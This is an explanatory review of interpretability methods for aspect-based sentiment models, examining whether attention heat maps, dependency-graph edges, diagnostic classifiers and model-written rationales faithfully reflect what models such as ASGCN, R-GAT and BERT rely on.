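# Attention weights and dependency graphs as explanations of aspect-based sentiment predictions

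## The task, the models and what counts as a faithful explanation

Aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA) is the natural language processing task of predicting the sentiment a text expresses toward one thing or feature it mentions, usually called the aspect. The sentence "great food but the service was dreadful" has two aspects, food and service, and the sentiment is positive for food and negative for service. *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network* (Tang, Qin and Liu, 2016) uses this sentence to introduce the problem, and *Does syntax matter?* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reuses it. It is a good test case because no single label for the whole sentence would be right. A system has to connect each aspect with its opinion word, the word that expresses sentiment toward it, which is "great" for food and "dreadful" for service.

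Papers on ABSA models often support a prediction by printing the sentence with some words shaded or with lines drawn between words. A highlight is any such marking of words, edges or paths that someone offers as the explanation of a prediction. A reader who sees "dreadful" in dark red beside the label "negative" will naturally conclude that the model got its answer from "dreadful". Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the model works and on what one wants from an explanation.

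### The datasets

SemEval is a series of shared tasks in which many teams build systems for the same data. *SemEval-2014 Task 4* (Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2014) released 3,841 sentences from restaurant reviews and 3,845 from laptop reviews. Annotators tagged every term that named an aspect and labelled it positive, negative, neutral or "conflict", which means that the sentence both praises and criticises the aspect. Later studies usually drop the conflict cases, which are rare.

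The 2016 edition covered eight languages and seven domains (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2016, *SemEval-2016 Task 5*). Its English restaurant data have 2,000 training and 676 test sentences. Some opinions in these data have no explicit target. In one example from SemEval's *Task 5* page, a customer criticises the service without naming it, by complaining of having to ask three times for a dish. Studies that need an aspect word remove such cases. The 2016 English training data consist of the corrected 2015 training and test data, so good results on both years are not independent.

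The third common source is Twitter. For *Adaptive Recursive Neural Network for Target-dependent Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2014) searched it for names such as "xbox" and "taylor swift" and labelled the sentiment toward each name by hand. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed about 82.5% of the time.

The counts below come from *Aspect-based Sentiment Classification with Aspect-specific Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Li and Song, 2019) and describe the data after cleaning. Each cell gives the number of positive, neutral and negative cases.

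| Dataset | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants 2014 | 2,164 / 637 / 807 | 728 / 196 / 196 |
| Laptops 2014 | 994 / 464 / 870 | 341 / 169 / 128 |
| Restaurants 2016 | 1,240 / 69 / 439 | 469 / 30 / 117 |
| Twitter | 1,561 / 3,127 / 1,560 | 173 / 346 / 173 |

A system that always answers "positive" is 65% accurate on the 2014 restaurant test, so respectable accuracy is weak evidence that a model has connected the right words. More importantly for judging explanations, the SemEval annotators marked aspects and polarities but not the words that justify a polarity. The data can therefore show that a prediction is right, but they don't include even the annotators' reasons for the correct answer.

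Researchers now also prompt large language models for this task, as in *Prompting Is All You Need* (2026). But the attention weights and graph edges that papers present as explanations come mostly from smaller networks trained directly on datasets like these.

### Attention weights

A neural ABSA model first turns the sentence into vectors, one for each word position. Many models do this with a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which passes through the sentence once in each direction and, at every position, joins the two running summaries into one vector, the hidden state. Attention then condenses the hidden states into a single vector:

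$$e_t = \mathrm{score}(h_t, a), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j)}, \qquad r = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t h_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and $a$ is a vector that represents the aspect. The scoring function gives each position a score $e_t$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$, which are positive and add up to one. The vector $r$ is the weighted average of the hidden states, and a last layer converts it into probabilities for the possible labels. Models differ in the scoring function. Zhang and colleagues use a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), while Tang and colleagues use a small trained layer. The models are usually trained only on the labels, without annotations showing which words should get weight.

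Tang and colleagues published their model's attention weights for the food-and-service sentence. The model repeats the attention step, each time starting from the previous result. These weights are from the fifth repetition, with "food" as the aspect, for one version that scores words by content alone and another that also uses each word's distance from the aspect.

| Word | Content only | Content and distance |
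|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| but | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| service | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| was | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| dreadful | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| ! | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Prediction for food | negative (wrong) | positive (right) |

The authors think the content-only model went wrong because it put its weight on "dreadful", probably because it lacked location information. They may well be right, but the table alone shows only that the weights and the label changed together.

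Even in this simple model, a word's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. Before averaging, the distance-aware version multiplies each word vector by 1 − d/n, where d is the word's distance from the aspect and n is the sentence length. The sentence has eight tokens, including the exclamation mark, so the factor is 7/8 for "great" and 3/8 for "dreadful", which is five places from "food". Multiplying these factors by the attention weights gives coefficients of 0.28 for "great" and 0.07 for "dreadful". The coefficients differ by a factor of about four, although the printed weights differ by a factor of less than two.

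### Graph convolution over a dependency tree

Attention can connect any word with any aspect, including the wrong one. In "Its size is ideal and the weight is acceptable", Zhang and colleagues note, attention-based models often take "acceptable" to describe the size. Their remedy, like that of many others, was to bring in grammar. A dependency tree links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. For the food-and-service sentence it looks roughly like this, with each word indented under the one it depends on:

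```
food
   great
   dreadful
      but
      service
         the
      was
```

"Dreadful" is the head of the second half of the sentence, with "service" as its subject and "was" as the linking verb. Dong and colleagues show the same pattern in "windows is better than ios", where "better" is the head.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each word's vector from the words linked to it. One layer of the graph convolution that Zhang and colleagues use is, in slightly simplified form,

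$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{d_i+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,W^{(l)}h_j^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ belongs to word $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is its LSTM hidden state. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the tree links words $i$ and $j$, or if they are the same word, and 0 otherwise. $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are trained parameters. Dividing by $d_i+1$, where $d_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $A$, stops words with many links from getting outsized vectors, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. (The full model also scales the vectors by distance from the aspect between layers.)

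Let word $i$ be "service". Its row of $A$ has ones for "service", "the" and "dreadful", so after one layer the vector for "service" contains a transformed copy of the vector for "dreadful". Some parsers instead make "was" the head of both "service" and "dreadful". Information from "dreadful" then needs two layers to reach "service", one to get to "was" and one to get from "was" to "service". In general, $L$ layers bring in only words at most $L$ links away. Zhang and colleagues chose two layers after pilot runs, so "great", which is three links from "service", is out of range. But "dreadful" is within two links of "food" under either parse, so the tree does not keep the wrong opinion word out of the vector for "food".

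This all assumes that links work in both directions. Zhang and colleagues also tried a directed version in which, as they describe it, words pass information up to the word they depend on. "Service" depends on "dreadful", so in that version no edge carries "dreadful" to "service". If that edge were essential, we would expect accuracy to drop sharply on sentences of this common form. With the directed version, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 74.14% on laptop reviews and rose slightly from 80.77% to 80.86% on the 2014 restaurant reviews.

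This may be because information can also reach the prediction by routes other than the graph's edges. The vectors that enter the first graph layer are LSTM states, which already contain information from the whole sentence. This model also uses the graph's output only to compute attention scores, as $a$ in the attention formula, while the vector $r$ that reaches the classifier is a weighted sum of the original LSTM states. An edge between "dreadful" and "service" therefore marks a path that information could take, but doesn't show that the prediction depended on it.

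### Faithfulness and plausibility

The words a highlight marks may differ from the words the model relies on when it computes a label, and both may differ from the words people rely on when they judge the sentiment. A highlight is faithful to the extent that it matches the words the model relies on. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, which in practice means that it matches what they would have marked themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and complain that many authors blur it.

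Researchers can collect human rationales, the words that annotators mark as expressing or justifying the sentiment. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) gives the example "I respect my collaborator", where the rationale is "respect". No comparable annotations exist for models, since nobody can annotate what a network relied on.

An explanation can easily be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. In the content-only column above, the highlight for food falls on "dreadful". This is an implausible reason for disliking the food, but it may be faithful, since the model did return the wrong label that "dreadful" would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system really works that way, its designer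 needs to know, however silly the explanation sounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous for a reader of ABSA papers, because a highlight on "dreadful" for service looks so sensible that it seems to need no further checking.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether a highlight matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the highlight. They also reject scoring highlights by how much they help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

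Tutek and Šnajder (2020) do not keep to this separation. *Staying True to Your Word* first describes a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision, but then defines the relevant words as those a human reader would judge relevant to the task. On that definition, a highlight that exposes a model's bad reason counts as unfaithful, which seems backwards. Keeping the two properties separate is safer. It also settles part of the dispute over whether attention is explanation, because the answer depends on which property is meant, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). The more recent *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) still treats attention as guaranteeing neither property.

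Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any highlight simplifies the model's computation, so a critic can always find some input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Scores that rate words

Testing a highlight requires another estimate of what the model relied on. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, which is the fall in the model's confidence when one word is masked. Zhong and colleagues write the score of word $i$ as $y - y_{-i}$, where $y$ is the model's confidence in its original label and $y_{-i}$ is its confidence in the same label with word $i$ masked. For example, if masking "dreadful" lowered the model's confidence in the label "negative" for service from 0.95 to 0.40 (invented numbers), the word's score would be 0.55.

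A gradient score uses calculus to measure how strongly the model's output would respond to a very small change in a word's input vector, without removing any words. A stronger response counts as greater importance. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many random combinations of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each word's coefficient is its score. Zhong and colleagues call their scores LIME-based, but they mask one word at a time, which is leave-one-out.

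These scores are also estimates, because putting one number on each word treats the words' contributions as independent. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heat maps in general but do not endorse it. It often fails for sentiment. In "never disappointing", an example from Tang and colleagues' error analysis, the effect of "never" depends entirely on the next word. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly avoid this problem because they delete or keep all the highlighted words together.

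Still, agreement between methods is informative. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should correlate with gradient-based scores. Raw weights may leave something out, since *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites results in which an attention weight combined with its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone.

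### Why a weight on a state is not a weight on a word

Shading a sentence by attention assigns each weight $\alpha_t$ to the word at position $t$, although the formula applies it to the hidden state $h_t$. Tutek and Šnajder state the assumption behind this reading, which is that the weight on a hidden state faithfully measures the importance of the input word at that position. A bidirectional LSTM computes every hidden state from the entire sentence, so the weight reflects, at best, the importance of the word in context.

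In the running example, the right-to-left pass reads "dreadful" before "was" and "service", so the states at those two positions can already contain its negative sentiment. A model could put most of its weight on "was" and almost none on "dreadful", yet still base its prediction on "dreadful". The shaded sentence would then make "was" look important and "dreadful" look unimportant. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate this mixing with a vector at the word "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good".

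The mixing can go so far that the weights hardly matter. Each hidden state can be written as a shared part plus a remainder, $h_t = u + \delta_t$. Because the weights add up to one, $r = u + \sum_t \alpha_t \delta_t$. Attention therefore affects only the remainders, and any sentiment information in $u$ reaches the classifier whatever the weights are. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar LSTM states are by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all states in the text. The average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets; on Yelp reviews it was 0.53, against 0.14 for vectors with random directions. In the same models, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although it makes up only 11.0% and 10.5% of the tokens. They suggest this may be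 because the states summarise the whole context instead of their own words. Their sentiment datasets have one label per text, so the figures do not carry over directly to ABSA, but the LSTM encoder is of the same kind.

Tang and colleagues had noticed the problem within ABSA four years earlier. Adding attention to an aspect-aware LSTM lowered its accuracy on restaurant reviews from 75.63% to 74.31%. They attributed the drop to attention selecting among states with "mixed semantics". Their own model therefore attends to plain word vectors, so each weight in its first attention step applies to a single word, which is not true of most ABSA models.

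Each layer of a transformer such as BERT recomputes every word's vector by mixing in information from all the other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients to estimate how much of each BERT vector still derives from the word at its own position. That share falls steadily with depth, though the word usually remains the largest single contributor. The paper also proves that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in the BERT studied), infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. One-sentence reviews are normally too short for this to apply, but the mixing happens at any length. A high weight on the last-layer vector at "dreadful" therefore probably concerns "dreadful" in part, but the weight doesn't show how large that part is.

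## What inspection of attention, paths and internal states shows

The highlights in ABSA papers usually come from inside the model. The shading of a word shows its attention weight, and the thickness of a line between two words can show an edge weight. A line can also trace the dependency path from the aspect to an opinion word. These pictures need no extra runs of the model. But most of these networks compute several sets of weights for each sentence, so a reader needs to know which set a picture shows and how the model uses it.

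### ASGCN: attention from the aspect back to the sentence

Zhang and colleagues call their graph network ASGCN, for aspect-specific graph convolutional network. Suppose the aspect is "service" in "great food but the service was dreadful!". Starting from the LSTM states $h_t$, ASGCN goes through these steps:

1. Two graph layers update the vectors along the dependency tree. Before each layer, the model multiplies every vector by a position weight. The weight is 7/8 for "was", 6/8 for "dreadful", 4/8 for "great" and zero for "service" itself, so the new vector for "service" comes entirely from the words around it.
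2. A mask sets the vectors of all the other words to zero. Only the vector for "service" remains, which we can call $q$. (If the aspect has several words, $q$ is the sum of their vectors.)
3. The vector $q$ serves as the aspect vector in the attention formula, with a dot product as the score, so that $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $\exp(h_t^\top q)$. The classifier then receives the weighted average of the LSTM states.

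The heat maps in the ASGCN paper show the attention weights $\alpha_t$. The tree affects these weights only through $q$, so a word can be dark without being close to the aspect in the tree. "Great" is out of range of the two graph layers, but it will still get a large weight if its LSTM state has a large dot product with $q$. A reader also can't tell from the map which edges mattered, because changing one edge changes $q$ and therefore the weight of every word.

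Zhang and colleagues printed heat maps for three test sentences and four models. ASGCN labelled all three sentences correctly. A version with ordinary convolution over neighbouring words got two right, an attention model called IAN got one, and MemNet, the deep memory network of Tang and colleagues, got none. In the food-and-service example, one of the three, MemNet labelled the food negative. Tang and colleagues had published weights from a version of MemNet that got this sentence right. The heat map for a given sentence can therefore depend on the version of the model or on the training run.

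The other two sentences were "The staff should be a bit more friendly" and a complaint about Windows 8. The authors write that ASGCN was right on both despite "a seemingly biased focus", which presumably means that the dark words were not the ones a reader would pick. They took this as a sign that the graph layers capture features spread over several distant words. That is possible, but if both well-placed and badly placed attention count in the model's favour, no heat map could count against it. A simpler reading is that the weights were a poor guide to what the model used on these two sentences.

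The paper reports ablations, which measure accuracy after removing a component. On laptop reviews, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 73.51% without the graph layers and to 72.05% without the mask. Both components therefore help on average, and the mask helps more than the graph on this dataset. The paper does not test whether the shaded words drove the predictions, so it remains unclear whether the weight on any particular word explains any particular label.

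### R-GAT: a tree rebuilt around the aspect

In ASGCN the graph only helps to compute attention weights. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational Graph Attention Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, gave it a more direct role. Their model, R-GAT, starts from an ordinary dependency parse and moves the aspect to the root. Words that the parse links directly to the aspect stay attached to it, and the links keep their grammatical labels. The model discards all other links and attaches each remaining word straight to the aspect with an artificial label, "n:con", where n is the word's distance from the aspect in the original tree. (Beyond four links, n counts as infinite.)

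For the food-and-service sentence, with the dependency tree shown earlier, the rebuilt trees have these links:

| Word | Link to "service" | Link to "food" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3:con | adjective modifier |
| food | 2:con | (aspect) |
| but | 2:con | 2:con |
| the | determiner | 3:con |
| service | (aspect) | 2:con |
| was | 2:con | 2:con |
| dreadful | subject | conjunct |

In R-GAT's graph, every word is one step from the aspect. The original parse has a path from "service" through "dreadful" and "food" to "great", which R-GAT replaces with a single link labelled 3:con. Explaining an R-GAT prediction with a path on the original parse therefore shows something that the model does not contain. A link alone is also weak evidence. In the table, the right and wrong opinion words for "food" are both its direct neighbours, and only their labels and meanings distinguish them.

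R-GAT computes two types of edge weight. Its attentional heads compare the vectors of the aspect and the other word, as in ordinary attention. Its relational heads use only the label on the link, so for "service" they must give "but", "was" and "food" the same weight. The model joins the outputs of all the heads, passes them through a trained layer, and classifies the resulting vector for the aspect. R-GAT therefore uses the edges to compute the prediction, which makes it a better candidate for edge-based explanation than ASGCN. But each edge has several weights, so there is no single one to draw, and the word vectors at the far end of each edge still come from an LSTM that has read the whole sentence. A drawing of only the grammatical links would also be incomplete, since removing the n:con links lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

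The R-GAT paper's one figure with attention weights covers three restaurant reviews and an older model, an LSTM with attention. The paper does not show R-GAT's own weights. In the first review, "like" is a verb, and the LSTM correctly gives it a high weight. In the second, "like" is a preposition, but it still gets a high weight and the prediction is wrong. In the third, the aspect is "chicken", the weight falls on "but" and "dried" instead of "fine", and the prediction is wrong again. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last result might have been different if the model had noticed the direct link between "chicken" and "fine". This is a reasonable motive for building R-GAT, but to show that the link has this effect, they would have needed to run R-GAT on the sentence with and without the link.

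### Matrices and hyperedges in recent models

Later models have more elaborate graphs, but the papers explain them in much the same way. *Multi-View Attention Syntactic Enhanced Graph Convolutional Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents MASGCN, a network that learns its edge weights. It computes a matrix of attention scores between all pairs of words. It then blocks every pair more than k links apart in the dependency tree, applies a softmax to the rest, and adds a learned positive number to each pair that the tree links directly. The model does this for every k from 1 to 10, which gives ten "views" of the sentence.

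Huang and colleagues print the matrix at these three stages for two sentences. In one, the weight between "coffee" and "OUTSTANDING" grows while the weights on unrelated words shrink. In the other, the aspect "roll" becomes more strongly connected to "BEST spicy" and less strongly to "great", which describes the salad. They conclude that the two cases "directly demonstrate the effectiveness of MASGCN".

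However, much of this change follows from the formula and would occur even in an untrained model. Blocking a pair sets its weight to zero, and the softmax distributes all the weight among the remaining pairs. The last step can only raise the entries for directly linked words. For k = 1 in the running example, "service" keeps a nonzero weight only for itself, "the" and "dreadful", regardless of the training data. The matrices do show that the masks work as designed.

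The contribution of a single dark cell to the prediction is also hard to determine. MASGCN combines its ten views using a second set of weights, which its formula allows to be negative. If a view had a negative weight, a large entry in its matrix would subtract the linked word's vector instead of adding it. The paper's ablations, like those for ASGCN, measure accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) but do not test the displayed entries.

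*GHI* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups words using hyperedges, which can join any number of words instead of just two. Three hyperedges follow fixed rules. One contains the words of the aspect, another the words near it in the sentence, and the third the words within two links of it in the dependency tree. The model also learns four adaptive hyperedges (six for tweets). For each of these, it weights every word and keeps the three or four with the highest weights as members in a sparse graph.

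Du and colleagues show the adaptive weights for two sentences. In one, the weights for "food" are high on the distant words "simple" and "satisfying". In the other, where the aspect is "Startup times", the phrase "two minutes" has a higher weight than "long", and Du and colleagues write that GHI "does not rely on the explicit modifier". They could have tested this causal claim by masking "long" and running the model again. The low weight does not establish it, because "long" can affect the prediction in other ways. If "long" is near the aspect, it is also in the fixed hyperedges. GHI also lets all words attend to one another, and it runs on top of DeBERTa, a language model that has already mixed information between words.

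It isn't clear that the adaptive hyperedges affect average accuracy on restaurant reviews. Du and colleagues report 90.97% accuracy for the full model and 90.08% without them. But the full model averaged 90.33% over five runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so 90.08% is within its normal variation. On Twitter the effect looks real, since accuracy without adaptive hyperedges was 75.63%, against a five-run average of 78.31% and a standard deviation of 0.38 points for the full model. But this comparison measures the effect of the whole component, not of the particular words it selects.

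### Explanations that a model writes

A highlight at least shows something the model computed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model*, moved further from the internals by training models to generate written explanations of their predictions. The model receives a tweet, its image, an aspect and a written list of the dependency links around that aspect. It outputs a label followed by a short explanation.

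The training examples came from a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which was given each tweet and image together with the correct label and asked to explain the label. A tenth of the results were checked by hand. The smaller models then learned to produce similar text. Nothing in this procedure connects the explanation to the computation behind the smaller model's own label. These models also write one token at a time and put the label first, so the words of the explanation cannot have influenced the label.

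A model that must justify a given label will find a justification whether or not the label makes sense, as one of their examples shows. The tweet reads "Barcelona Crowned 2016 La Liga Champions, Suarez Sink", and the dataset labels the sentiment toward Suarez as negative. The larger model's explanation was that "Suarez Sink" suggests his role led to a downfall, and the smaller model's was much the same. But the tweet looks like a truncated headline, in which case Suarez was probably sinking the other team and the label is doubtful.

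The researchers scored the explanations by their overlap with the larger model's text and by the preferences of three AI judges and ten volunteers. Each volunteer chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 tweets. Of the 1,000 votes, 488 went to the version that was given only links close to the aspect, 299 to the version with the full tree and 213 to the version without a tree. These votes are good evidence that the dependency links make explanations more plausible, but they are not evidence that the explanations are faithful. The researchers also corrupted a distant word in the tree to simulate noise, but they recorded only the change in accuracy.

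### Attention heads in BERT

Examining all of a model's attention heads is more systematic than showing only one. Xu, Shu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding Pre-trained BERT for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*. They further trained the standard BERT model to guess masked words in more than 20 gigabytes of Amazon and Yelp reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then examined its 144 heads on SemEval data, with 150 examples each from the laptop and restaurant domains.

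Only two to four heads, all in the middle layers, connected aspects with their opinion words or with informative context words such as "has". Some other heads attended to special marker tokens, to the previous or next word, or to the whole sentence. An author choosing a heat map from a transformer with 144 heads can probably find one that links "service" to "dreadful", and the reader will not see the others.

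In two-dimensional plots, BERT's vectors for the aspects grouped by product type and meaning, with little sign of whether the opinion was positive or negative. Xu and colleagues think this is because BERT was trained to predict missing words. Predicting "screen" in "The [blank] is clear" requires identifying which thing the sentence describes, and the positive sentiment of "clear" doesn't help with that.

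However, when they trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from these same vectors, it reached an F1 of 83%. The paper does not specify which kind of F1 this is. If it is an average over the positive and negative classes, 83% is far above guessing, and the vectors contain a good deal of sentiment information that the heads and plots did not reveal. But if it is the F1 for the positive class alone, a classifier that always answered "positive" would do slightly better, scoring about 84% on the 2014 laptop test data and 88% on the restaurant data, leaving out neutral cases. They also studied BERT before any training for ABSA, and that training may change what the heads do.

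### Diagnostic classifiers

Xu and colleagues' classifier is a diagnostic classifier, a small model trained to predict some property of a word from another model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors must contain information about the property. *Diagnostic Classifiers for Explaining a Neural Model with Hierarchical Attention* (Geed, Frasincar and Trusca, 2023) applies the method to each layer of an ABSA model, LCR-Rot-hop++.

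This model splits the sentence into the aspect, the words to its left and the words to its right, and runs a separate LSTM over each part. Its "rotatory" attention alternates between the aspect and its context. The model uses the aspect's average vector to weight the left-hand words, then uses the resulting summary of those words to weight the words of the aspect. It does the same on the right and repeats the whole process three times. In each round, another attention step weighs the left and right summaries against each other.

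Geed and colleagues trained classifiers for five properties of words. They took parts of speech and grammatical relations to the aspect from automatic parsers. For a word's sentiment and the kind of aspect it concerns, they used a hand-built knowledge base of restaurant terms, with a sentiment dictionary as backup for sentiment. The fifth property is the word's sentiment if the word has a grammatical relation to the aspect, and "no sentiment" otherwise. These are the classifiers' F1 scores in percent, weighted by class size.

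| Property of the word | BERT embedding | LSTM state | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 70.0 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Kind of aspect | 61.9 | 62.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 58.2 |
| Related to the aspect | 78.0 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Sentiment | 80.8 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Sentiment if related to the aspect | 85.3 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 85.6 |

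The clearest gain is in the third row, where information about which words relate to the aspect becomes easier to extract after the LSTMs and mostly survives the attention rounds. The paper concludes that the network learns which words relate to the aspect and what sentiment those words have. It also suggests that information about parts of speech declines because predicting sentiment does not require it.

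The table only partly supports the first conclusion. The last row starts at 85.3 and ends at 85.6, so almost all of the combined information was already in the BERT embeddings before LCR-Rot-hop++ processed them. The gain in the third row may come from information about word distance. Each context LSTM starts or stops at the edge of the aspect, so its states can record how close a word is to the aspect, and nearby words are more likely to be grammatically related to it. The diagnostic classifiers are also fairly powerful, with 500 to 1,100 neurons each, and could have learned some of the task themselves. Running them on the states of an untrained network would have shown how much, but the study has no such comparison.

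A model may also encode information without using it. Geed and colleagues' classifiers receive the internal vectors and the word labels, but never the sentiment prediction. If the final layer of LCR-Rot-hop++ were replaced with one that always answered "positive", every number in the table would stay the same. High scores therefore show what information a final layer could use, while an explanation must show what it does use. Low scores do not establish that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that the classifier failed to extract.

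### Explaining the same model by replacing words

Another group at Erasmus University Rotterdam, again including Frasincar, studied how predictions respond to changes in the sentence instead of inspecting the models' internals. In *Local Interpretation of Deep Learning Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Lam, Liu and colleagues (2024) explained both LCR-Rot-hop++ and its simpler predecessor, LCR-Rot-hop. For each review sentence, they generated 5,000 variants by replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech, recorded the model's label for each variant, and fitted a simpler surrogate model to the results. They tried three kinds of surrogate: SS-LIME, which is a linear formula like LIME's; Anchor, which looks for a set of words that is enough to keep the label; and SS-LORE, which grows a small decision tree.

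The main measure is fidelity, the share of variants on which the surrogate and the original model agree. For LCR-Rot-hop++, it was 97.6% for SS-LIME, 98.5% for the decision rules of SS-LORE and 88.4% for Anchor. However, the model labelled 88.1% of the variants positive, so a surrogate that always predicted "positive" would have done about as well as Anchor. SS-LIME's 95.6% for LCR-Rot-hop is more convincing because that model labelled only 71.8% of the variants positive.

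SS-LORE also produces counterfactual rules, which specify a change to the sentence that should lead to a different label. When Lam and colleagues made these changes and ran the models again, the label predicted by the rule appeared in only 33.7% of cases for LCR-Rot-hop and 49.0% for LCR-Rot-hop++. This check is closer to a test of faithfulness than anything in the papers on ASGCN, R-GAT, MASGCN or GHI, because the rules' predictions could turn out to be wrong. However, it tests only the surrogates. Lam and colleagues did not compare their word scores with the models' attention weights, so their study doesn't show whether attention would have done better or worse.

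The SS-LIME results contrast with those of the diagnostic classifiers. Four readers chose the words in each sentence that expressed an opinion of the aspect. In five randomly chosen sentences, an average of only 0.75 of the four words that SS-LIME ranked highest for LCR-Rot-hop++ were among the readers' choices. For "The only positive thing about Misoposto is the nice location", the readers chose "positive" and "nice", while SS-LIME ranked "only", "is", "thing" and "location" highest. The model wrongly predicted a positive label. Five sentences are very few and SS-LIME is itself an approximation, but this is what one would expect if a model encoded the sentiment of the right words but based some of its predictions on others.

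### Which sentences get shown

The 2014 test sets contain 1,120 restaurant cases and 638 laptop cases, but the case studies cover only three sentences for ASGCN and two each for MASGCN and GHI. None of the papers gives a rule for choosing them. Du and colleagues come closest to a general result. They measured how far the words in GHI's adaptive hyperedges lie from the aspect across the SemEval data, and found that most are inside it or close by. This shows where the weights generally fall, but not whether the model needs those words.

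Lam and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of sentences can matter. Besides the random sentences, they selected five with an algorithm that favours sentences whose influential words also matter across the dataset. For LCR-Rot-hop++, the average number of top words that matched the readers' list rose from 0.75 for the random sentences to 1.55 for the selected ones, with the same model and method of explanation. They reported that they then preferred this algorithm for their remaining examples because its sentences agreed best with what readers expected. An author who picks examples by eye is likely to do something similar without reporting it.

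The selected examples also tend to be ones that a paper's proposed model classifies correctly. In the ASGCN case study, the new model is right every time and only the older models make errors. The multimodal paper's case study has the same pattern, and the R-GAT paper shows attention going wrong only in the kind of model that R-GAT was meant to replace. Readers cannot learn from such examples how often a sensible-looking highlight comes with a wrong label.

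Wrong predictions may quite often come with plausible-looking dependency links. Wang and colleagues read 100 restaurant cases that R-GAT had misclassified and sorted them by cause. In the largest group, with 46 cases, the annotators had marked the sentiment as neutral. Wang and colleagues found that most of these sentences contain an opinion modifier with a direct dependency link to the aspect. With BERT in place of the LSTM, the neutral group grew to 50. A drawing of the tree for such a sentence would look just like those for correct predictions, with a short link from the aspect to an opinion word. The link may even be a faithful explanation of the error, if the modifier led R-GAT to predict a sentiment where the annotators saw none. Testing this would require removing the modifier or the link and checking whether the predicted label changes.

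## Experiments that change the attention weights

The most direct way to test an attention heat map is to change the weights and run the rest of the model again. Suppose a model labels the service negative and puts 80% of its attention on "dreadful". If this weight explains the label, moving it to another word should change the label or lower the model's confidence. If the output stays the same, the weight can't have mattered much, even if the heat map looks sensible.

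Experimenters change the attention weights after the model has computed its hidden states, so those states stay the same. This tests whether the prediction depends on the weights, not whether it depends on a particular word. A prediction can depend heavily on the word "dreadful" and still change little when the attention weights change.

### How different weights can give the same output

In this invented example, a model reads "service was dreadful" and produces the two-entry hidden states below. Its classifier adds the two entries of the averaged vector $r$ to get a score $z$, and its confidence in "negative" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

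| Word | Hidden state | Score of this state alone | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service | (2.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| was | (2.1, 0.9) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| dreadful | (2.2, 1.1) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Weights A give $r = (2.17, 1.07)$, a score of 3.24 and a confidence of 0.962. Weights B give $r = (2.10, 0.93)$, a score of 3.03 and a confidence of 0.954. One heat map would highlight "dreadful" and the other "was", but the confidences differ by less than 0.01.

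The three states are nearly alike because the LSTM has already spread the sentiment of "dreadful" to its neighbours. Without an LSTM, the vectors for "service" and "was" would carry no sentiment. If the three scores were 0, 0 and 4, switching from weights A to weights B would lower the confidence from 0.961 to 0.599.

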